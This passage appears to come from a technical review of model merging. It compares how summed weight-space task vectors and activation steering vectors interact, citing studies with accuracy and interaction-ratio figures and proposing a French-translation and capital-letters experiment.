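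Overlap has predicted interaction less well in language models. Zhu and colleagues also measured the overlap of singular vectors in each layer, along with cosine similarity and how often two vectors change a weight in opposite directions. They report that measures like these failed to predict which unseen pairs would interact. In the follow-up, cosine similarity between the weight vectors had a correlation of only 0.25 with interaction in new pairs. These measures don't depend on the prompt, so they could not explain why the same pair interacts on code but hardly at all on maths.

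*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) also uses overlap between tasks. It finds output directions that several tasks share, then splits each task vector into a shared part and a unique part. A plain sum counts a shared part more than once, which is the problem First-Copy solved for lists of words. On eight image tasks, the split raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.0% to 73.6%, although accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.3% to 88.5%. The split also adds more strengths to tune, which may account for some of the gain.

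### A language vector plus a task vector

The closest match to the composite tasks in this field would be adding a vector for French to a vector for maths and testing the model on maths problems in French. The analogy formula in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* suggests a way to do it:

$$\tau_{\text{French maths}} = \tau_{\text{English maths}} - \tau_{\text{English text}} + \tau_{\text{French text}}$$

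This is the same parallelogram as in the experiments on lists of words, with language in place of the choice of word. It works only if both effects apply to inputs that neither fine-tuning included, in this case French maths problems. Under strict weight disentanglement, neither effect would apply to these problems, and the model should treat them as the base model does.

None of the studies covered here tests adding a language vector to a separately trained task vector. *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025) comes close. It takes a vector from further pretraining on text that mixes two languages, adds it to a multilingual model, and then fine-tunes the result on the task. This fine-tuning lets the model adapt to the language vector, so good results wouldn't show that adding separately trained vectors works.

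Zhu and colleagues combined their English-to-French translation vector with the vectors for five other tasks. The table gives the interaction ratios in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Translation plus | Translation prompts | Average over six kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30.9% | 16.6% |
| Summarisation | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| Instructions | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Code | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Maths | 5.0% | 6.1% |

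Translation and maths interacted least on average, but a translation vector comes from training a model to translate English text into French, not to answer maths problems in French. The ratios also don't show whether the merged models could do either task. A model that answers maths problems in English and translates only when asked to could have a low ratio for translation plus maths.

### What carries over to activations

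Adding weight changes, like adding activation vectors, doesn't specify the order of the tasks, because the sum gives the same merged model whichever task should come first. A model could learn the order from examples of the composite task, but the resulting weight change would be a direct vector, not a sum.

Fading effects are less of a problem for weight changes than for activation vectors. Xu couldn't replace a persona's words with a state at one position, and the effect of an activation vector added at one token fades over longer answers. A weight change applies at every token, so its effect doesn't have to last from the prompt to the end of the response. However, researchers can't restrict it to certain tokens without an extra mechanism. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, whereas activation vectors seem mostly to trigger abilities it already has, so a sum of weight vectors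 may be less limited by what the base model can do.

The good results from merging weights transfer least to activation vectors because, in most of those experiments, each input calls for one task and the merge succeeds if the other vectors don't interfere. Two activation vectors added at the last token of "cat" are both meant to act on the same word. For a fair comparison, researchers could fine-tune one model on French translation and on capital letters, extract activation vectors for the same two tasks, and test how often each sum turns "cat" into "CHAT". They would also need to vary the prompt format, since the template alone can determine whether the same merge looks additive.
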